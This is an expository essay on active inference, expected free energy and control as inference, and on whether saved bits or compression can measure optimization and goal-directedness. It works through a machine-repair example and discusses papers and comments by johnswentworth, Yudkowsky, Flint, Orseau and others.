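Expected code length favours the working machine, but expected free energy favours the random one because it gives the repairer credit for reading the gauge and resolving uncertainty that the plan itself created. If the randomness comes from the gauge instead, the readings have the same distribution but provide no information, so the repairer gets no credit. Gottwald and Braun make the more general point that two actions with the same effect on observations can rank differently depending on how noisily states produce observations.

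When the agent sees the state directly, there is no ambiguity and the information gain is H(p), so G reduces to KL(p‖g). In *Reward Maximisation through Discrete Active Inference*, Da Costa, Sajid and colleagues (2020) define G this way for fully observed problems. The agent is then the matcher from the earlier comparison. With β = 1, G is 1.81 bits for the patch and 0.64 bits for the 60% overhaul, so the agent chooses the overhaul with probability 0.69.

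Each bit of information is also worth a fixed 1/β units of utility, whether or not the agent can use it. Suppose the repairer is about to patch a machine and will never see it again. Examining the frame would provide 0.97 bits about whether it is sound. With β = 1, the repairer would give up almost a full unit of utility to examine it, which is the difference between a limping machine and a broken one. An expected utility maximizer would give up at most 0.4 units if the examination could still change the choice of repair, and nothing if it couldn't. Friston and colleagues also reward information about the parameters of the agent's model and, in their 2025 paper, about its structure. Rewarding information about structure leads a simulated agent to seek the observations that best distinguish between hypotheses about the rule of a puzzle.

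Another odd consequence of preferences over observations is that a limping machine with its needle stuck at "working" scores 0.81 bits, the same as a working machine. Preferences over hidden states avoid this. *Reframing the Expected Free Energy* (2024) shows that one version of the score with such preferences equals the expected code length of the state and observation together, minus the entropy of the state. The equality requires the forecast and the target to agree on how states produce observations.

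### Sharp preferences and planning depth

Da Costa and colleagues ask when an active inference agent maximizes reward. They consider problems with finitely many steps, where the agent knows the rewards and all transition probabilities. The agent's preferences must be concentrated on the histories with the highest reward, which corresponds to letting β grow without limit.

In the repair example, a matcher with β = 1 prefers the overhaul to the patch once the overhaul's chance of success exceeds 0.17. This threshold rises to 0.45 with β = 10 and to 0.495 with β = 100, approaching the utility maximizer's threshold of 0.5. We have to take a limit because if g gave "working" a probability of exactly one, both actions would have an infinite score, since the patch leaves the machine limping and the overhaul may break it.

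Sharp preferences are enough for a single decision, but the standard scheme can fail over longer horizons because it compares fixed sequences of actions. Like the marginal MAP planner, its agent can't make its plan depend on what examining the frame will show.

A recursive version called sophisticated inference considers what the agent would do after each possible result. Da Costa and colleagues prove that it can maximize reward over any finite horizon in the limit of sharp preferences, and they extend the analysis to hidden states. In this limit, the information bonus that distinguishes active inference becomes negligible next to utility and only breaks ties. The agent still gathers information it can use, as any expected utility maximizer would.

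### Active inference and control as inference

Levine's approach, in which the planner conditions on an invented success variable, is also called control as inference. *On the Relationship Between Active Inference and Control as Inference* (2020), by Millidge, Tschantz, Seth and Buckley, compares it with active inference. In Rosas and colleagues' summary of the result, the main difference is that reward enters the model as a prior over outcomes in active inference and through the success variable in control as inference.

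Other differences are easier to remove. *Applications of the Free Energy Principle to Machine Learning and Neuroscience* (2021) notes that active inference usually selects whole plans when states are hidden, while control as inference usually selects single actions when states are visible. Either theory can do both if reformulated. *Active Inference or Control as Inference?* (2020) derives a formulation equivalent to active inference from optimal control with partial observations.

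How preferences enter the model can change the decision. Suppose an overhaul works only one time in five, the repairer sees the result directly, and both actions have equal prior probabilities. With β = 1:

| Method | Patch | Overhaul | Favours |
|---|---|---|---|
| Expected utility | 1 | 0.4 | Patch |
| Conditioning on success (average of 2^u) | 2 | 1.6 | Patch |
| Expected free energy (lower is better) | 1.81 | 1.69 | Overhaul |
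| Drawing a goal from g, then inferring the action (probability) | 2/7 | 5/7 | Overhaul |

Gottwald and Braun discuss the last method as a naive way to condition on a desired distribution. They object that the agent picks a goal for its desirability without considering whether it can reach it. Only an overhaul can leave the machine working or broken, so the method gives overhauling a probability of 4/7 + 1/7 = 5/7, however rarely an overhaul succeeds.

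They also show that one published version of active inference, which multiplies the forecasting model directly by the desired distribution g, is a special case of control as inference with reward log g. *Spike-based Belief Propagation in Nonlinear Dynamical Systems* (2026) uses a model of this form and notes that it requires no explicit reward function, although specifying g also specifies a reward function, up to a constant.

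Gottwald and Braun then ask whether an agent should match the desired distribution or whether it is enough to reach outcomes with a high desired probability. Homeostasis seems to favour the second answer. If an animal's preferred temperatures form a bell curve around 37 degrees and it can control its temperature perfectly, minimizing expected code length would keep it at 37 degrees, while matching the distribution would require it to vary its temperature on purpose. Gottwald and Braun suggest that the spread could describe a decision-maker who accepts a wide range of outcomes, but such a decision-maker need not want to experience the whole range.

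### Does expected free energy follow from variational free energy?

Proponents often present expected free energy as the natural extension of variational free energy to the future. If organisms minimize free energy now, the argument goes, they should choose plans that will minimize it later. Millidge, Tschantz and Buckley (2020), in *Whence the Expected Free Energy?*, dispute this. Averaging variational free energy over predicted observations gives a different quantity, which they call the free energy of the future. It contains the agent's beliefs about s after the observation, where expected free energy contains the beliefs from before. Therefore

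expected free energy = free energy of the future − I.

So the reward for information doesn't come from extending variational free energy to future observations. Millidge and colleagues argue that this extension, the free energy of the future, discourages exploration. Variational free energy includes a penalty for moving beliefs away from the prior. Averaged over future observations, this penalty equals the expected information gain, so information gain is penalized instead of rewarded.

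Whether there is a net penalty depends on how preferences enter the model. Millidge and colleagues derive expected free energy by combining preferences over observations with accurate beliefs about the state given the observation. If we use the same combination in the free energy of the future, the beliefs cancel and only the expected code length remains. An agent that minimizes the free energy of the future, which is the direct extension of variational free energy, then maximizes expected utility.

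Millidge and colleagues instead propose minimizing the divergence between the predicted future and the desired one. With exact inference, this divergence equals the risk without the ambiguity. The objective makes the connection to matching explicit, but it gives the random gauge a perfect score of zero.

Friston's group has also derived expected free energy from physics. *A free energy principle for a particular physics* (2019) shows that, for systems that settle into a steady state, it is an upper bound on the surprise of the system's future state. *Path integrals, particular kinds, and strange things* (2022) derives it from the probabilities of a system's paths, under additional constraints. Friston and colleagues cite this later derivation as the source of the formula. These results could explain why certain physical systems look as if they minimize expected free energy, but they don't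 give someone with a goal a reason to prefer it to expected utility.

### Deriving the planner by adding priors

Researchers have recently looked for a variational free energy whose minimization does produce such plans. In *Expected Free Energy-based Planning as Variational Inference*, Nuijten, van de Laar and de Vries multiply the forecasting model by the preferences and by three "epistemic priors". These priors favour plans that lead to uncertain states, to states that produce unambiguous observations, and to observations that provide information about unknown parameters. The variational free energy of the combined model equals the average expected free energy of the plans, plus a complexity penalty for departing from the forecasting model and a constant.

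In the repair example, the first of these priors gives each plan a weight of 2^H, where H is the entropy of the resulting state. Before the repairer's preferences are taken into account, the patch has a weight of 1 and the 60% overhaul has a weight of 1.96.

Nuijten and colleagues say that they constructed the priors to make this decomposition work. Their theorem therefore shows that one can write expected-free-energy planning as variational inference, but it doesn't answer Millidge's question of why an agent should have these priors. The priors also depend on the trial distribution q that the agent is fitting. Gottwald and Braun had criticized earlier versions of active inference for this dependence, because the target changes during the optimization and the procedure is no longer ordinary variational inference. Nuijten and colleagues treat the optimization as a fixed-point problem and report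 that gradient descent converged reliably in all their tests.

*Active Inference is a Subtype of Variational Inference* expresses a similar objective as an entropy correction. At each step, it adds

H(observation given state and parameters) − H(next state given current state and action)

to the variational free energy. Minimizing the sum penalizes ambiguous observations and rewards uncertain transitions. The paper also derives a message-passing algorithm whose cost doesn't grow exponentially with the number of steps, though it grows with the square of the number of states. Some components of the algorithm have no known functional form, which the paper acknowledges as a gap between theory and implementation.

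Nuijten, van de Laar and de Vries tested their objective on three tasks. In the T-maze, a reward is in the left or right arm, and a cue in another location shows which. In the Reactivity Maze, the agent has to learn which of two goals is correct, but visiting the cue sends it to a random location, so its next move must depend on where it lands. It can also take a safe reward of 0.33 instead of trying for 1. In DoorKey, the agent sees only the nine squares around it and must find a key, open a door and reach a goal. The table shows success rates over 200 episodes for each maze and 100 for DoorKey.

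| Method | T-maze | Reactivity Maze | DoorKey |
|---|---|---|---|
| Epistemic priors | 100% | 100% | 89% |
| Planning entropy correction | 52% | 17% | 89% |
| Preferences only | 48% | 0% | 4% |
| Sophisticated inference | 100% | 94% | Not feasible |
| Standard expected free energy | 100% | 61% | Not feasible |

In both mazes, the agents with epistemic priors always visited the cue, while those with only preferences or the planning correction never did. An agent using standard expected-free-energy planning visited it in only 66% of Reactivity Maze episodes, because a fixed plan can't include a reaction to what the agent will learn. In DoorKey, the epistemic priors didn't change the success rate, and the agent took slightly longer with them than with the planning correction alone (30.7 steps against 27.3). The researchers explain that the agent sees the key and door as it moves, so it doesn't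 have to seek information separately.

These results don't show that agents need a reward for information. In the T-maze, a correct choice earns 1 and a wrong one −1, so going straight to an arm is worth 0 on average and visiting the cue first is worth 1. Any expected utility maximizer that can plan to follow the cue will visit it. The planning correction failed because its planned actions depend on the agent's location and not on what the cue will reveal. The most informative comparison would have been a method that maximizes expected reward while taking the agent's future beliefs into account, but none of the five methods did this.

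### The dark room, and whether a preference can be a belief

In a review of johnswentworth's post, Leon Lang asks why, if organisms minimize surprise, they don't find a dark, quiet room and stay there. Lang considers the answer that people first predict a desirable world and then change the world to fit that prediction, but isn't sure whether to accept it.

That answer works if surprise is measured relative to g. A dark room is easy to predict, but it is very surprising in this sense for an animal whose g assigns high probability to food and company.

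Rewarding information would not be enough without such preferences. Gershman considers a version in which the agent scores observations by its own forecast p instead of g. The score is then H(o) − I, which equals the ambiguity. It can't fall below zero, and a completely dark room, where every observation is certain, already achieves zero. (Gershman says that this version maximizes information gain when the plan fully determines the observations, but then there is no information to gain.)

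Evidence must also not change the preferences. After a month in the dark, a sensible forecaster expects more darkness. If the agent revised g in the same way, it would come to prefer the dark. So the agent needs two distributions over the same outcomes, one that it updates from experience and one that it doesn't, and calling both beliefs hides this difference.

Gershman similarly objects that for someone born into poverty, a lack of basic goods is probable but not desirable. One could reply that g describes the species. Creatures that spent much time in bad states left fewer descendants, so evolution may have given us the belief that such states are improbable. This could explain where the preferences came from, but g would still have to be unaffected by the poor person's own experience. Gershman concludes that the theory may be "just Bayesian decision theory in disguise", as long as one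 can choose the probabilities to fit the utilities, and the identity shows that this is exactly right for the preference term.

Friston and colleagues argue that the information term sets active inference apart. The information an observation provides depends on what the agent already believes, so no fixed value function over states can represent it. But decision theorists routinely handle hidden states by defining value over beliefs, and Gershman points out that one can also count information gain as a utility. Since expected utility already includes the value of useful information, the theories differ most clearly on information the agent can never use. An experimenter could test this by measuring how much people will give up for such information, and whether they will give up the same amount per bit when the information becomes useful.

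## Can saved bits measure how strongly a system optimizes?

Saved bits alone can't identify an optimizer, because any behaviour saves bits under some model. They also can't show which of two optimizers is stronger, because the number of bits saved depends on the arbitrary scale β. Both uses seem natural because maximizing expected utility shortens the expected description of the world, and johnswentworth encourages them by defining optimization as the reduction of expected code length under a fixed model.

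### A goal distribution for every behaviour

Suppose a clumsy repairer drops a machine and breaks it. If "broken" has utility 1 and the other two states have utility 0, then with β = 1 the goal distribution is 1/4 for working, 1/4 for limping and 1/2 for broken. "Broken" takes one bit to describe and the other states take two, so dropping the machine minimized the description length. The same reasoning applies to any system:

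1. Whatever a system does, some utility function ranks it highest. We can give utility 1 to the history that actually happened and 0 to every other history.
2. Every utility function on a finite set of histories has a goal distribution.
3. By the identity, whatever maximizes expected utility minimizes expected code length under that goal distribution.
4. So whatever a system does, it minimizes expected code length under some goal distribution.

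If this is true of every possible system, it can't be evidence that a particular one optimizes. *Defining optimization*, a wiki page from the research group Dovetail, compares this argument to the familiar one that any sequence of choices maximizes some utility function. Dovetail doesn't consider the first argument a serious challenge, but says a good definition of optimization has to deal with it.

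The second and third steps are mathematics, so a definition can avoid the conclusion only by restricting the first. That step works because a history records everything the system did. If the states record only the machine's condition, some behaviours are harder to rationalize. Suppose a repairer could leave the machine in any of the three conditions for certain, but chooses between them by rolling a die. Rolling the die maximizes expected utility only if all three conditions are equally good, so an observer who knows that the repairer isn't indifferent can rule out that the repairer is maximizing expected utility.

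The observer therefore has to limit the possible goals in advance, perhaps by penalizing complicated ones (see the next section). Alternatively, the observer could infer g from ten repairs and check whether it predicts the next ten. The AI theorist Eliezer Yudkowsky (2008) explains this in terms of evidence in *Measuring Optimization Power*. The observer uses some of the evidence to establish that a mind exists, what it wants and how capable it is. The hypothesis is worthwhile only if it then improves predictions by more bits than were used to establish it.

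### A ball, a thermostat and a stone

Even with a fixed g, johnswentworth's definition requires only that the expected code length an observer calculates keep falling to its minimum. A ball rolling slowly down a slope meets this condition. If the ball can be at height 3, 2, 1 or 0 and its utility is minus its height, the code lengths with β = 1 are 3.91, 2.91, 1.91 and 0.91 bits, so it saves one bit per step. A faster ball would overshoot and briefly climb the other side, but it still meets the condition if utility is minus its total mechanical energy, which friction reduces. A ball that gets stuck in a dip halfway down doesn't meet the condition under this g, but it does under another g that ranks the dip as highly as the bottom.

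Dovetail accepts that such systems optimize and regards agents as the more interesting class. Yudkowsky is less willing to attribute goals. If a coin always lands heads, we can say so without adding that it wants to. On his view, attributing a goal helps when we can predict where a system will end up but not how it will get there. Someone who can calculate the ball's path doesn't need to attribute a goal to it. Yudkowsky acknowledges that this criterion depends on what the observer knows, and that a sufficiently powerful mind might not need to attribute goals to humans either.

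A thermostat is a harder case. Suppose it is set to 20 degrees and utility is minus the distance from 20. When the room is at 16 degrees, the thermostat turns on the heating and saves four bits, again with β = 1. A heater that is stuck on and warms the room to 28 degrees fails under this g, but passes under one centred on 28. Each device brings the room to its own final temperature wherever the room starts, so to tell them apart we have to change something else, such as the outside temperature. If it gets five degrees colder outside, the thermostat keeps the room at 20, while the room with the stuck heater cools to about 23.

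*The ground of optimization* (Flint, 2020) includes this kind of resistance in its definition of an optimizing system. Such a system tends to move from a wide range of starting configurations, its basin of attraction, towards a smaller set of target configurations, and continues to do so despite disturbances. A capped bottle keeps water in, but it is not an optimizing system because it doesn't bring spilled water back. Colliding billiard balls don't qualify either, because nudging one ball changes where they all come to rest.

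Flint counts a ball in a valley as a weak optimizing system. Adding a robot that can lift the ball over barriers makes the system more robust. If no barrier appears, the ball reaches the bottom with or without the robot, and the number of bits saved is the same, so it doesn't measure the robot's contribution. The code length also doesn't measure how many starting points the system can work from or how large a disturbance it can withstand, although johnswentworth says that an optimizer should work from many starting points and compares this to Flint's perturbations.

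Flint also asks whether a tiny change could give the system a different target and leave it equally robust. Turning the dial does this for the thermostat, but redirecting the ball requires reshaping the valley. These criteria separate the thermostat from the ball better than saved bits do, but they don't produce a single number, so we can't use them to decide whether a system that withstands large disturbances of three kinds optimizes more than one that withstands small disturbances of ten kinds.

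Some systems have only one option. Rajcic and Søgaard (2025), in *Goal-Directedness is in the Eye of the Beholder*, imagine replacing a mouse that looks for cheese in a maze with a stone. The stone can't move, so its random and optimal behaviour are the same. It also satisfies johnswentworth's inequality for every g, because its only option is automatically the one with the shortest expected description. Rajcic and Søgaard conclude that goal-directedness can't be measured objectively, and that the proposed measures capture only how well a formal model fits a system. The measures aren't arbitrary, since two observers who agree on the goal, the available actions and the standard of comparison will get the same number, but those choices are difficult to justify.

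### Counting bits with and without β

Turning a broken machine into a working one saves 2β bits, so the number means little without β. For any β, this is twice the saving from turning a broken machine into a limping one, but that ratio is just a ratio of utility differences. We also can't compare the bits saved by two repairers with different utility functions, since nothing fixes one's β relative to the other's.

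Yudkowsky's measure needs only a ranking of the states. We count the states that are at least as good as the one achieved, divide by the total number of states, and take the negative logarithm. Of the machine's three states, only "working" itself is at least as good as "working", so it scores log 3 = 1.58 bits. "Limping" scores 0.58 bits and "broken" scores 0. These numbers are the same whether the utilities are 2, 1 and 0 or 200, 100 and 0.

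The number of saved bits depends on how we divide up the states. If we distinguish 14 ways of being broken, there are 16 states, and "working" scores 4 bits. Yudkowsky allows for this by letting a probability distribution replace the count, so that the score reflects how surprising a result at least this good would be if nothing were optimizing. Suppose a machine left alone ends up working with probability 1/8, limping with probability 1/8 and broken with probability 3/4. Then "working" scores 3 bits and "limping" scores 2, however many ways of being broken we distinguish. But we then need to know how likely each outcome would have been without the repairer.

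Because the measure ignores the gaps between utilities, it can misrank uncertain actions. An overhaul that works 40% of the time has an expected utility of 0.8, below the patch's 1. But if we count three states and average the scores, the overhaul gets 0.4 × 1.58 = 0.63 bits and the patch gets 0.58. Yudkowsky suggests that when we know the utilities, we could instead measure how unusually high a plan's expected utility is among all possible plans. This ranks the two actions correctly, but requires a way to count plans.

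A high score is not always evidence of an optimizer, either. We also need to know how probable the result would be if there were an optimizer. A commenter on Yudkowsky's post pointed out that if every optimizer would achieve at least 100 bits, then a result of 10 bits is evidence against an optimizer, even though a result at least that good would happen by chance only once in 1,024 tries.

### Choosing the baseline

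One measure tries to account for the gaps between utilities without depending on their scale. It measures each state's utility from the worst state upwards and calculates expected utility under the default distribution, which describes what would happen without the agent. The score is minus the logarithm of the share of this expected utility that comes from results at least as good as the one achieved. If the machine's three conditions are equally likely by default, "working" provides two thirds of the expected utility, so it scores 0.58 bits. But adding an explosion with utility −100 and probability zero to the list of states raises the score to 1.57 bits, although nothing about the repair has changed.

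Scott Garrabrant suggested measuring how far the default distribution must move to reach an expected utility at least as high as the agent's. The distance is the KL divergence from the default to the nearest such distribution. For the 60% overhaul, again with three equally likely conditions by default, the distance is 0.044 bits. For a machine that is certain to work, the distance is infinite, because the default gives positive probability to states that are now impossible. Reversing the order of the divergence reduces this to 1.58 bits. The nearest distribution then has the same form as the bounded decision-maker's choice probabilities, with β determined by the required expected utility.

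Garrabrant's score for an uncertain action is not an average of the scores for its possible results. If we want a measure that is such an average, ranks actions by expected utility, gives zero for no improvement, and stays the same when utility is rescaled, it has to be the gain in expected utility over the default, divided by a utility difference that we choose as the unit. The result is a proportion rather than a number of bits.

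*Evaluating the Goal-Directedness of Large Language Models* (Everitt, Garbacea and colleagues, 2025) uses a proportion of this kind. A score of 0 means that an agent does no better than choosing actions at random, and 1 means that it makes full use of its capabilities. The repairer who can examine the frame before choosing between a patch and an overhaul has an expected utility of 1.1 when choosing at random and 1.6 when making the best use of the examination. Always overhauling without looking has an expected utility of 1.2, so a repairer who does this scores (1.2 − 1.1)/(1.6 − 1.1) = 0.2. A weaker repairer who couldn't examine the frame would score 1 for the same behaviour, so the measure separates effort from ability. It also requires someone to find out what each agent can do.

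MacDermott, Fox and colleagues (2024), in *Measuring Goal-Directedness*, adapt the maximum-entropy model that researchers use to infer rewards from behaviour. They measure how much better one can predict an agent's actions by assuming it pursues a given utility function than by assuming it acts at random. Since the method fits β to the behaviour, multiplying all the utilities by ten doesn't change the score. The stone scores zero for every goal. A repairer who replaces, patches and does nothing with frequencies 4/7, 2/7 and 1/7 scores 0.21 bits, and one who always replaces the part scores 1.58 bits.

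*Thermodynamic Measure of Intelligence* (Chattopadhyay, 2026) uses what physics would do without control as the baseline. The score is the relative increase in the probability of results that are rare under the baseline but valid, where the meaning of "valid" depends on the domain. If broken machines recover by themselves one time in a thousand and a repairer gets 60% of them working, the repairer scores 599. A ball rolling downhill scores zero because its ordinary motion is the baseline, although it saves bits under johnswentworth's definition.

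The scores also reflect the size of the system. One of Chattopadhyay's examples is Maxwell's demon, an imaginary being that sorts fast molecules from slow ones. The demon applies the same rule to a cubic millimetre of air and to a cubic centimetre, but the logarithm of its score is a thousand times larger for the cubic centimetre.

The table gives these measures for a repairer who always replaces the part, so the machine always works. In this example, the machine's three conditions would be equally likely if the repairer acted at random or stayed away.

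| Measure | Baseline | Score |
|---|---|---|
| Bits saved under g | Expected code length beforehand | β bits |
| Yudkowsky | Number or default probability of states | 1.58 bits |
| Share of default utility | Default distribution and worst state | 0.58 bits |
| Garrabrant | Default distribution | Infinite |
| Everitt and colleagues | Random actions and the agent's capabilities | 1 |
| MacDermott and colleagues | Random actions | 1.58 bits |
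| Chattopadhyay | Behaviour without control | 2 |

### Small targets and high stakes

In the comments on johnswentworth's post, localdeity objected that satisfying a strong preference can involve very little compression. Suppose the world has 2^100 possible states, and localdeity dislikes 2^98 of them, chosen at random, and likes the rest equally. Specifying one of the liked states takes 99.585 bits instead of 100, so satisfying this preference saves only 0.415 bits, however much localdeity cares about it.

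johnswentworth called this a feature. Three quarters of all states are acceptable, so the target is easy to hit, and other agents give up little by letting localdeity have it. He added that the size of a change in utility means nothing by itself, since multiplying a utility function by 0.00001 leaves the preferences the same, whereas compression gives a meaningful sense of large and small changes.

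But the 0.415 bits are −log(3/4), which is Yudkowsky's measure, not a saving under a goal distribution. If liked states have utility 1 and disliked states 0, moving from a disliked state to a liked one saves β bits under a goal distribution, and moving from a random state to a liked one saves 0.25β bits on average. johnswentworth's point about scale is correct for Yudkowsky's measure but wrong for the expected code length in the post's own definition, because multiplying the utilities by 0.00001 with β fixed also multiplies the savings by 0.00001.

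localdeity replied that one can make the stakes matter by using three levels of utility. Let half the liked states be worth 2 and the other half 1, and let the disliked states be worth 0, −100 or −10^100. These are different preferences, with very different attitudes to risk. Reaching a state worth at least 1 still scores 0.415 bits by counting. But moving from a disliked state to one worth 1 saves β bits in the first case, 101β in the second and about 10^100 β in the third. The code length therefore reflects the stakes but not the size of the target, while the count reflects the size of the target but not the stakes.

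The commenter tailcalled raised a similar problem about a server. When an engineer speeds up a slow algorithm, the server uses the freed capacity for many unknown but presumably useful tasks. Its state becomes harder to predict, which looks like the opposite of compression. tailcalled saw that g can give the slow state a long description even if that state is simpler, but worried that this might lead to improper distributions.

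With finitely many states, a system can save bits without reducing entropy. Suppose a server has one slow state with utility 0 and 1,024 fast states with utility 1. With β = 1, the slow state takes about 11 bits and each fast state takes about 10. If an engineer makes the server fast, with each fast state equally likely, she saves one bit. But the entropy of the server's state rises from 0 to 10 bits. By Yudkowsky's count, the improvement is only 0.0014 bits, because 1,024 of the 1,025 states are fast.

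johnswentworth answered that the optimization target isn't the whole system, and suggested describing only the program's running time, with its output held constant. If the running time is either slow or fast, the count gives one bit for "fast". So the answer works, but it lets the choice of variable decide whether the engineer achieved one bit or almost nothing.

### Bits and effort

johnswentworth's reply that a large target is easy to hit suggests that saved bits might measure difficulty. localdeity gave two counterexamples. Typing 100 digits of one's choice selects one possibility out of 10^100, which is 332 bits. Raising one's net worth to a trillion dollars, from somewhere between zero and a trillion, selects one possibility out of about 10^12, or 40 bits. Yet typing the digits is enormously easier.

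In the other example, a wall has ten rows of ten cubby-holes, and there are ten heavy rocks. One person wants the rocks in the bottom row, another wants them in the left column, and a third wants them in the top row. If the rocks are identical, each person wants one arrangement out of about 1.7 × 10^13, which is 44 bits. But if the rocks start at the level of the bottom row, the top row takes twice as much lifting as the left column, and the bottom row takes none.

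johnswentworth replied that the example leaves out most of the world. Energy matters because it is limited and we can use it for many purposes. If lifting the rocks uses energy that could have shortened the description of something else, the lost opportunity is also a cost in bits. Suppose the repairer has one charged battery, which can either lift the rocks or power the repair of a broken machine. Lifting the rocks then costs the 2β bits that the repair would have saved. He noted that the theorems people usually use to justify expected utility also assume such a resource, and use it as a measuring stick.

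This correctly describes how one agent should choose. The rocks and the machine belong to the same state of the world, so a single code covers both, and β cancels when the agent compares the two uses of the battery. But the result is an opportunity cost, which depends on what else the agent wants. If the battery had no other use, the opportunity cost of lifting the rocks to the top row would be zero, although lifting them would take the same work. *A Mathematical Theory of Value* (2026) instead defines value as the rate at which an agent converts a scarce physical resource into progress towards its goal. This definition distinguishes the digits, which take little of the resource, from the fortune, which takes a lot, but it still requires a unit of progress for each goal.

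localdeity then brought in thermodynamics. A charged battery has relatively few possible microscopic states, and the waste heat it produces has many. Someone who uses the battery to turn a huge stone die to a chosen face therefore ends up with more possible states than someone who prefers to leave the battery charged, although turning the die is the more costly choice.

If the goal concerns only the die, all states with the chosen face up have the same utility, and therefore the same code length, whether the energy is in the battery or scattered as waste heat. Yudkowsky makes a similar point about a switch that decides whether the world is saved. Forcing the switch into the right position may release a photon of waste heat, but nobody's utility depends on the photon.

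localdeity's last example is harder to answer. A third person uses the same amount of energy to arrange 1,000 small dice. Choosing the face of one die selects one possibility out of six, or 2.58 bits, and choosing the faces of 1,000 dice takes 2,585 bits. Including the cost of the energy doesn't reduce this difference, because the small dice use no more energy than the big one.

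## Two description lengths: of the world and of the goal

Any behaviour saves bits under some goal distribution, so an observer who wants to make predictions has to limit the goals. One way is to penalize complicated ones, which requires a second description length. The first length is the number of bits needed to describe the world under a goal distribution g, such as 0.81 bits for a working machine in the repair example with β = 1. The second is the number needed to state g itself, or the utility function behind it. The identity between expected utility and code length concerns only the first length.

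With only three states, even a strict limit on the goal's description length does little. There are six ways to rank the states without ties, so a ranking takes about 2.6 bits, and "broken is best" is as short as "working is best". A limit starts to matter when one goal has to account for many choices.

### Short goals and intricate worlds

In a comment on johnswentworth's post, Sonata Green asked about someone who wants a wall with as many cubby-holes as possible for keeping pigeons. Each added hole makes the wall more complex, because there are more ways to arrange eleven holes than ten. johnswentworth replied that smooth walls can have even longer descriptions under g.

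Suppose the wall has 100 places for holes, more than 50 holes would make it collapse, and each hole is worth one unit of utility. Under g with β = 1, a smooth wall takes 147 bits to describe and any wall with 50 holes takes 97. In ordinary language, the smooth wall has the shorter description. The word "smooth" is enough, while specifying one of the about 10^29 ways to place 50 holes takes 96 bits. The goal of making as many holes as possible without collapsing the wall can still be stated in one sentence.

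If a short goal has a single best state, that state also has a short description, namely "the best state according to this goal". Finding that state may take far too long, as with the best move in chess. So the best states under a short goal can be intricate either because many are equally good, as with the walls, or because the single best one is hard to compute.

The earlier example from localdeity, who dislikes a random quarter of 2^100 states, shows the reverse. No rule summarizes the list of disliked states, so stating the goal takes about 10^30 bits. Yet a liked state could be as simple as a row of 100 zeros. Reaching a liked state scores only 0.415 bits by Yudkowsky's count.

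### A two-part code for behaviour

An observer can include the goal's description length by using the two-part code from statistics, where the hypothesis is a utility function and the data are the system's choices. Suppose a system chooses between two options 100 times and takes the one with higher utility 90 times. Listing the choices directly takes 100 bits. If the utility function takes 20 bits to state, the observer can state it first and then encode whether each choice agrees with it. When 90% of choices agree, each agreement takes 0.15 bits and each exception takes 3.32, so the choices take 46.9 bits and the total is about 67.

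An observer who can't assume the rate of 90% in advance has to state it as well, which raises the total to about 71.

A utility function chosen to reward exactly what the system did predicts every choice, so the second part of the description takes no bits. But stating that function means specifying the rewarded option in each of the 100 cases, which takes about 100 bits and so saves nothing over listing the choices directly.

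The saving of 33 bits is strong evidence of a pattern. If the choices were coin flips, a code fixed in advance would have at most about a one in nine billion chance of saving that much. With a 20-bit goal, the system must take the better option in at least 76 of 100 choices for the code to save anything. At 90% accuracy, each choice saves 0.53 bits, so after 38 choices the savings exceed the 20 bits needed to describe the goal.

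### Wrapping a rule in a goal

A system can follow a pattern without having a goal. Suppose a clockwork switch alternates between left and right for 100 turns, and the rule "alternate, starting on the left" takes 10 bits. We can turn this rule into a utility function that gives 1 for following it and 0 otherwise. If that adds 5 bits, the resulting goal takes 15 bits and predicts every turn, which saves 85 bits. By this standard, the clockwork looks more like an agent than the system with the 20-bit goal.

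The same construction works for any deterministic system. A utility function that rewards following the shortest description of the system's behaviour is longer than that description only by the fixed length of the wrapper, the code that turns the description into a utility function. Compression therefore can't distinguish agents from other systems, even when the description length of the goal is counted. A complexity penalty rules out the rigged utility function for 100 patternless choices, but it does not rule out a utility function wrapped around the description of a simple mechanism.

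An observer can respond by comparing an explanation that uses a goal with one that doesn't. The clockwork takes 10 bits to describe without a goal and 15 with one, so the goal is redundant. Another response is to forbid utility functions that refer to the system's own actions.

### Agents and devices

The comparison with rivals builds on the work of the philosopher Daniel Dennett. In his terms, we take the physical stance when we predict a system's behavior from its construction and the laws of physics, and the intentional stance when we predict its behavior by treating it as a rational agent with beliefs and desires. The choice between them depends on which stance predicts better for the effort it takes.

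*Agents and Devices* (Orseau, McGill and Legg, 2018) turns this into a calculation and illustrates it with three cases. If we say that a falling stone wants to reach the ground, we still have to explain why its path is a parabola, so Newton's laws are the better description. For a thermostat, the mechanical rule "start heating if it is too cold" and the goal "keep the temperature near the setting" are about equally simple. The neural network that proposes moves in the Go program AlphaGo only reacts to the board, but "it wants to win at Go" is a much shorter description than a mechanical one, which would have to list a vast number of weights.

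Their observer starts with even odds that a system is an agent or a device. A device is a rule from inputs to outputs, and an agent is a utility function combined with a planner that usually picks the best action. Each class is a weighted mixture of many hypotheses. If M_g and M_d are the probabilities that the agent and device mixtures give to the observed behaviour, then

P(agent | behaviour) = M_g / (M_g + M_d).

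In terms of code length, each bit by which the agent description is shorter doubles the odds in its favour.

They tested this with a triangle that moves through a grid containing walls and four coloured balloons. A device sees only its last move and the type of cell in front of it. If it always makes the same move in a given situation, that move takes 2 bits to describe the first time, 1.3 the second and 1 the third. An agent has one of four goals, each to reach a particular balloon. The table shows their results converted to bits.

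| Movement | As a device | As an agent |
|---|---|---|
| Running in circles for 25 steps | 26 | 54 |
| Turning at each wall | 29 | 66 |
| Going straight to a balloon | 26 | 16 |
| Reaching a balloon in 66 steps instead of 36 | 121 | 104 |
| Heading for one balloon, then another | 93 | 44 |
| Moving at random for 100 steps | 204 | 208 |

When the triangle goes straight to a balloon, the odds are about 940 to 1 that it is an agent. The triangle that takes the slow route is also classified as an agent, because a simple reaction is unlikely to produce even a clumsy approach to a hard-to-reach balloon. Neither description is useful for the random walk, since listing 100 moves in four directions takes only 200 bits. In the fifth case, the agent description allows the goal to change occasionally. Without that allowance, it takes 133 bits, and the triangle looks like a device.

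This test avoids the wrapper problem because both classes are narrow. No device in the test can represent the map, and no agent can have the goal of running in circles. But the result therefore depends on which devices and goals are listed. Orseau and colleagues admit that one might be tempted to say the wall-follower "wants to avoid walls", but that goal wasn't on the list, so we don't know how it would have compared.

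If the classes of agents and devices include everything a computer can do, members of each class can again be described as members of the other. Orseau and colleagues note that a general class of devices contains an interpreter for agents, so describing an agent as a device adds at most the length of the interpreter. Wrapping a device as an agent also adds at most a fixed length, so the two code lengths for a deterministic system differ by at most a constant, however long one observes it.

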